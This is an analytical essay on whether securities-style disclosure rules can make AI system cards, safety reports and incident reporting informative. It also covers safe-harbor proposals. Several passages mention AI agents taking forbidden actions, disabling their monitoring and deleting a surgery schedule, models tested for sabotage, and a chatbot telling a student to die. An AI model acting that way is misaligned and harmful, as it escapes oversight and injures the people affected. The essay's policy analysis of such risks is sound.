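Judges and SEC staff were less likely to find fault with long, standardized risk factors, and companies copied wording that judges had accepted. AI developers have no accepted wording to copy, because courts do not appear to have decided yet what a state AI law requires in a transparency report. Once a court or regulator approves one developer's text, the others will have good reason to copy it. The laws in California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so one template might satisfy all three.

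A law that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed in July also adds a new kind of reviewer by requiring large developers to have an independent audit (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). Auditors who check only whether a developer followed its own framework will reward vague commitments, because a developer can hardly fail to do "appropriate testing". Vague text will be a disadvantage if auditors check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic.

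The 2005 requirement for risk factors narrowed the gap in disclosure between companies with little fear of lawsuits and those with more. AI disclosure laws will probably do the same for the topics they cover, since developers differ widely in how much they disclose and the laws compel the least open large developers to publish something. But researchers will find it hard to show that the laws caused the change, because companies' disclosures can become more alike without a law. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at incidents in which AI discriminated against groups or produced toxic content about them. Before 2024, companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk in 85% of these cases, compared with 3% since then. Many kinds of AI warning became more common at the same time after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests a shared shock more than the effect of any one rule.

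Disclosures can also become less informative as they grow more alike. Early studies found that companies that warned about cybersecurity were more likely to suffer a breach later, so the warnings were useful. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, that link weakened after the SEC issued guidance on the subject in 2011, because companies began to include the warnings regardless of their own exposure. If every AI developer has to discuss sabotage by its models, readers will no longer be able to tell which developers are worried and which are complacent from whether they discuss it, and will have to compare the evidence they present.

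The finding about format rules carries over least well. The SEC's 2020 amendments failed to shorten risk factors because companies still had legal reasons to write long ones. AI developers have no safe harbor that rewards extra warnings, and much of a system card's length comes from test results. A page limit might therefore shorten system cards, but it would probably remove the wrong material. A developer that had to cut a 200-page card to 20 pages would keep its conclusions and drop much of the evidence for them.

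### Warnings and reassurances

A more serious objection to the whole comparison is that the two kinds of document tend to be biased in opposite directions. Self-interest leads a company to put too many warnings in its risk factors, but it leads a developer to sound too confident in a system card or leave something out.

Most measures of boilerplate cannot detect that kind of bias. Suppose two developers test their models for sabotage. The first runs five tests. Its model fails one, and the developer spends three pages explaining the failure before concluding that the risk is low. The second leaves out the test its model would probably fail, reports four good results in half a page, and reaches the same conclusion. The second card is shorter, just as full of figures, and may share no phrases with other cards. Because the measures used on risk factors cover only the text that appears in a document,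 they would miss the omitted test and rate the second card at least as highly as the first, although it is much less informative.

Companies also omit risks from their risk factors. In half of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not do so in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media.

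In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet's annual reports before and after the incident both warned about that type of harm. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, threatening their revenue, but neither report had a matching warning.

Companies warned in advance about only 1% of the harms to society, far less than chance would predict. A company that warns about many types of risk will have covered some incidents by luck, so the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year. In the shuffled data, companies had warned about 29% of the harms to society. The overall share of undisclosed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the share for harms to society barely changed.

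An undisclosed risk may be immaterial to investors, in which case the company had no duty to mention it. The share of incidents counted as undisclosed depends on how finely the researchers sorted the risks. It was still 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and 26% when any warning about harm from AI counted as disclosure. But an incident counted as disclosed if the company mentioned the right type of risk, even if it described the danger poorly.

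Item 1A can therefore contain too many warnings about some risks and too few about others. Companies write at length about what might hurt them and much less about what they might do to other people. The securities record does contain evidence about omissions, so the contrast with system cards is less sharp than it first seems. But the gap in disclosure is widest for harms to society. These harms may cost the company little, though the researchers could not observe those costs. A developer writing a card has reason to omit different facts, including anything that might delay a release. Allmendinger and colleagues cite one comparison of model cards with recorded incidents, by Rao and others, which found that developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation.

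Warnings about AI can also serve the developer's interest. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that existential risk has been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it helped the company stand out as the careful one. A frightening account of a model's hacking skills also advertises a capable product, whereas a bicycle company's warning that its supplier might fail does not attract customers. Readers of a system card therefore cannot assume that the alarming passages are the honest ones, and need to check the evidence for alarming and reassuring claims alike.

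### Are safety assurances more like forecasts?

Like a sales forecast, a claim of low risk benefits the company if people believe it, rests on judgment about the future, and usually comes with caveats. The similarity suggests that readers should start with the claim and ask which caveats would change it, rather than treat the number of caveats as a measure of candor.

But a sales forecast soon meets the facts. If the bicycle company misses its forecast, everybody knows within about a year. A quiet year says very little about whether a developer was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the true risk is 0.5% a year or 5% a year. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99.5% in the first case and 95% in the second. After one quiet year, the reader should put the probability of the lower figure at:

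0.995 ÷ (0.995 + 0.95) = 51%

After ten quiet years, it would still be only 61%. No model stays in use unchanged for ten years, so the developer will have made new claims about new models long before anyone can judge the first claim.

A developer can make its assurances easier to check by predicting events that are more common than catastrophes. For example, it could predict that its agents will take a forbidden action in no more than one in 10,000 real tasks. If customers run two million tasks, the developer should find at most about 200 such actions. If it finds 900, the assurance was wrong, and the next report can explain why. This check would show whether the developer understands how its models behave, though it would not directly measure the risk of catastrophe. It would work only if the developer counted honestly and its monitoring caught most of the forbidden actions.

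The comparison with forecasts also fails where an assurance describes the present. "Our monitoring stops most deletions" is already true or false when the developer writes it, so securities law would not protect it as a forecast, and readers should not excuse it on that ground.

An overall rating of "low" comes closest to an opinion in the sense of *Omnicare*. A company can mislead people with a sincere opinion if it leaves out facts about the opinion's basis. Anthropic may well have believed the rating in its August risk report, but it left out of the public version some examples that made METR think less of the company's monitoring. The most useful question about an assurance is therefore what an informed critic with full access would want to add, not whether the developer is sincere.

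### Too few documents and a price that measures something else

Researchers could study risk factors statistically because thousands of companies file them and investors trade their shares. Some AI developers are now publicly traded too. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so a researcher could measure how its share price moves when it publishes a system card.

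The share price's reaction to a system card would be hard to interpret, because the price reflects what the card means for profits. A card that describes a big jump in hacking ability might raise the price because investors expect more sales, even if it convinces careful readers that the model is more dangerous. A fall in price could reflect poor results on coding tests rather than the risks the card describes.

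There are also too few cards. Suppose that a worrying disclosure typically lowers the share price by 0.39%, and that other news moves the price by about 4% over the same few days (one standard deviation). To distinguish the effect from chance, the average has to be about twice its standard error, so a researcher would need:

(2 × 4 ÷ 0.39)² ≈ 420 such disclosures

If all 13 developers in the transparency index were publicly traded and each published four worrying cards a year, collecting about 400 cards would take about eight years. By then, the first year's cards would describe models that hardly anyone still used. Averaging over long periods made sense for risk factors because a company's debts and suppliers change slowly. Research on AI will have to rely more on close reading of individual documents, even though readers will disagree about how to interpret them.

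### People who never read the document

The 0.39% in that example comes from coal and metal mines, where researchers have tested whether securities disclosure can protect people who are not investors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine owners that file with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so any effect must come from putting them in front of investors. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners do not file. In an early version of the work, safety citations and injuries both fell by about 11%.

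Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports on a later draft that covered 151 mine owners. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, but the mines also became less productive. Another paper from the project, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they reported an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue when miners face immediate serious harm.

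Mine owners apparently improved safety because investors, or perhaps the managers themselves, paid more attention to records that had been easy to ignore. Miners benefited without having to read anything. This is encouraging for people an AI model might harm, because almost none of them will read a system card.

The conditions for mine-safety disclosure were unusually favorable, though. Government inspectors wrote the citations, the same categories applied to every mine, and injuries are common enough to count. AI developers choose many of their own tests, and the catastrophes that worry them most have not happened. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a record of actual incidents, kept to a common standard by somebody other than the developer, and a longer system card would not replace it.

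### Could the SEC govern AI through disclosure?

The most developed plan for using the securities system in this way comes from Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council. They want investors to get better information about AI, and they expect markets to reward companies that manage it well with cheaper capital. The plan has five parts:

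- SEC guidance on which AI risks and incidents are material
- a new item for AI incidents on Form 8-K, the form on which companies report important events within four business days
- a section of the 10-K on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, and which outside suppliers it depends on
- enforcement against misleading claims about AI
- tighter limits on how much money a company can raise privately before it must report to the SEC

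The incident item is the most promising part because it would require companies to report something that had happened, so they could not present it as a possibility. The existing record suggests a need for it. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 and found that they were overwhelmingly about business deals and results. A language model classified two-thirds of the filings with usable text as positive news. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied.

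The weak point is the trigger for reporting, because a company would report an incident only if it had a material effect on its operations, customers, compliance or financial results. Lost traffic at Turkish news outlets would not qualify unless it also had a material effect on Alphabet, and neither would an agent that disabled its monitoring but did no damage. A bigger company could do more harm to others without having to file. Amazon and Apple had rarely warned of the relevant type of risk before their AI systems injured workers or failed users, perhaps because a single incident matters little to companies of their size.

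The mine-safety rule avoids this problem. A mine owner has to file an 8-K when it receives an imminent danger order, whether or not the order is material to investors. An AI rule could likewise list events that always require a report, such as a model gaining unauthorized access to somebody else's computers. Such a rule would give up the plan's main selling point, which is that investors and courts already understand the materiality standard. It would also probably need an act of Congress, as the mining rule did.

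The proposed guidance and 10-K section are more likely to produce boilerplate. Strauss and colleagues present the SEC's 2011 cybersecurity guidance as a model, but after it was issued, warnings became a poorer sign of which companies were exposed. Their suggestion to label the main AI disclosures with standard machine-readable tags would help. Readers could then compare companies and spot changes from year to year, which seem to contain most of the new information in risk factors.

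Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported to the SEC when Strauss and colleagues wrote their brief, which explains how companies that large could stay private. Since 2012, a company has generally had to register only once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who lack the wealth or income to count as accredited investors. The count excludes employees paid in shares and treats an investment vehicle as one shareholder, however many people invest through it. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind such vehicles and might cap private fundraising at $1 billion. Anthropic has since listed, which closes part of the reporting gap without a new rule. OpenAI still does not report, and this is a large gap because Allmendinger and colleagues link it to more incidents than any SEC-reporting company except Alphabet.

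The current SEC is unlikely to adopt the plan. In December 2025, its Investor Advisory Committee voted for a milder proposal, as Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. Companies would define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report on important uses. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins replied that existing rules already require companies to disclose anything material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025).

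In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly and applying its full disclosure rules to fewer companies, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026). It also proposed rescinding its climate rules. Atkins said at the time that disclosure requirements should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior", as quoted in Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). Strauss and colleagues want to use disclosure to discipline how companies deploy AI, which is close to what Atkins wants to avoid.

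### A safe harbor for candid AI reports

Developers reasonably complain that the present rules can penalize them for finding and publishing their models' failures. A safe harbor could remove part of that penalty, but experience with securities filings suggests that lawmakers should be very careful about what it protects.

Some proposals would protect the developer from liability for the harm itself. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, offered developers a liability shield tied to publishing safety reports, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The shield would have covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, even if a model had materially helped someone make or use a biological or nuclear weapon (Fortune, 2026). A developer could also have met the bill's requirements by agreeing to European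 safety rules or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to BillTrack50's summary. OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it, and its head of US state policy called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

Such a law would go well beyond the 1995 safe harbor, which stops investors from suing over a forecast when they could have read the warnings that came with it. The Illinois bill would have stopped disaster victims from suing over their injuries, even though they had never seen the report and could have done nothing about it. The developer would also have benefited mainly from having a report, rather than from what was in it. Lawyers would have worked out the least that a court would accept, and other developers would have copied it.

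The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate, is narrower. According to its text on Congress.wiki, it would protect a developer from lawsuits over its product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor, uses the product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a model card and a specification and keep both up to date. It could redact trade secrets, but only those unrelated to safety. This makes more sense because a doctor can read a card and decide how far to trust the model, but the patient still can't do that and would lose the right to sue the company that knew most about the error.

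The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, takes the opposite approach. Its model bill would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, on the grounds that developers have the training data and test results and are best placed to prevent harm. The institute also objects to contracts that shift liability to the businesses that use the models. Under such a law, developers would face fewer claims if their models were safer, but would not gain immunity by publishing a candid system card.

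Other proposals protect information sharing. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* records doubts about shielding developers from claims over harm, but suggests a safe harbor might help companies share safety information with each other. Some commenters also wanted protection for researchers and auditors who test AI systems in good faith. These ideas are less likely to produce boilerplate, because competitors and auditors have little use for generic warnings.

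A similar protection could apply to published reports of failures. If a developer promptly reported an incident with dates, numbers and causes, plaintiffs could not quote the report as an admission, but they could still use the underlying records and sue over the harm. In the earlier example of the deleted surgery schedule, the injured patient's lawyers could demand the test logs and show that monitoring had stopped only 5 of the 12 deletions. A vague statement that models "may behave unexpectedly" would not be protected, because it reports no incident.

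This would avoid the main mistake of the securities rule, which rewards warnings about things that have not happened. Developers might still report many trivial failures to protect themselves, though a long list of real failures would be more useful than one of hypothetical failures. The protection would also be fairly weak. Plaintiffs' lawyers would read the report to learn which records to request, so a developer that feared lawsuits might still prefer to disclose nothing. Strengthening the protection would mean keeping the records themselves out of court, and patients who sued could not then use them as evidence.
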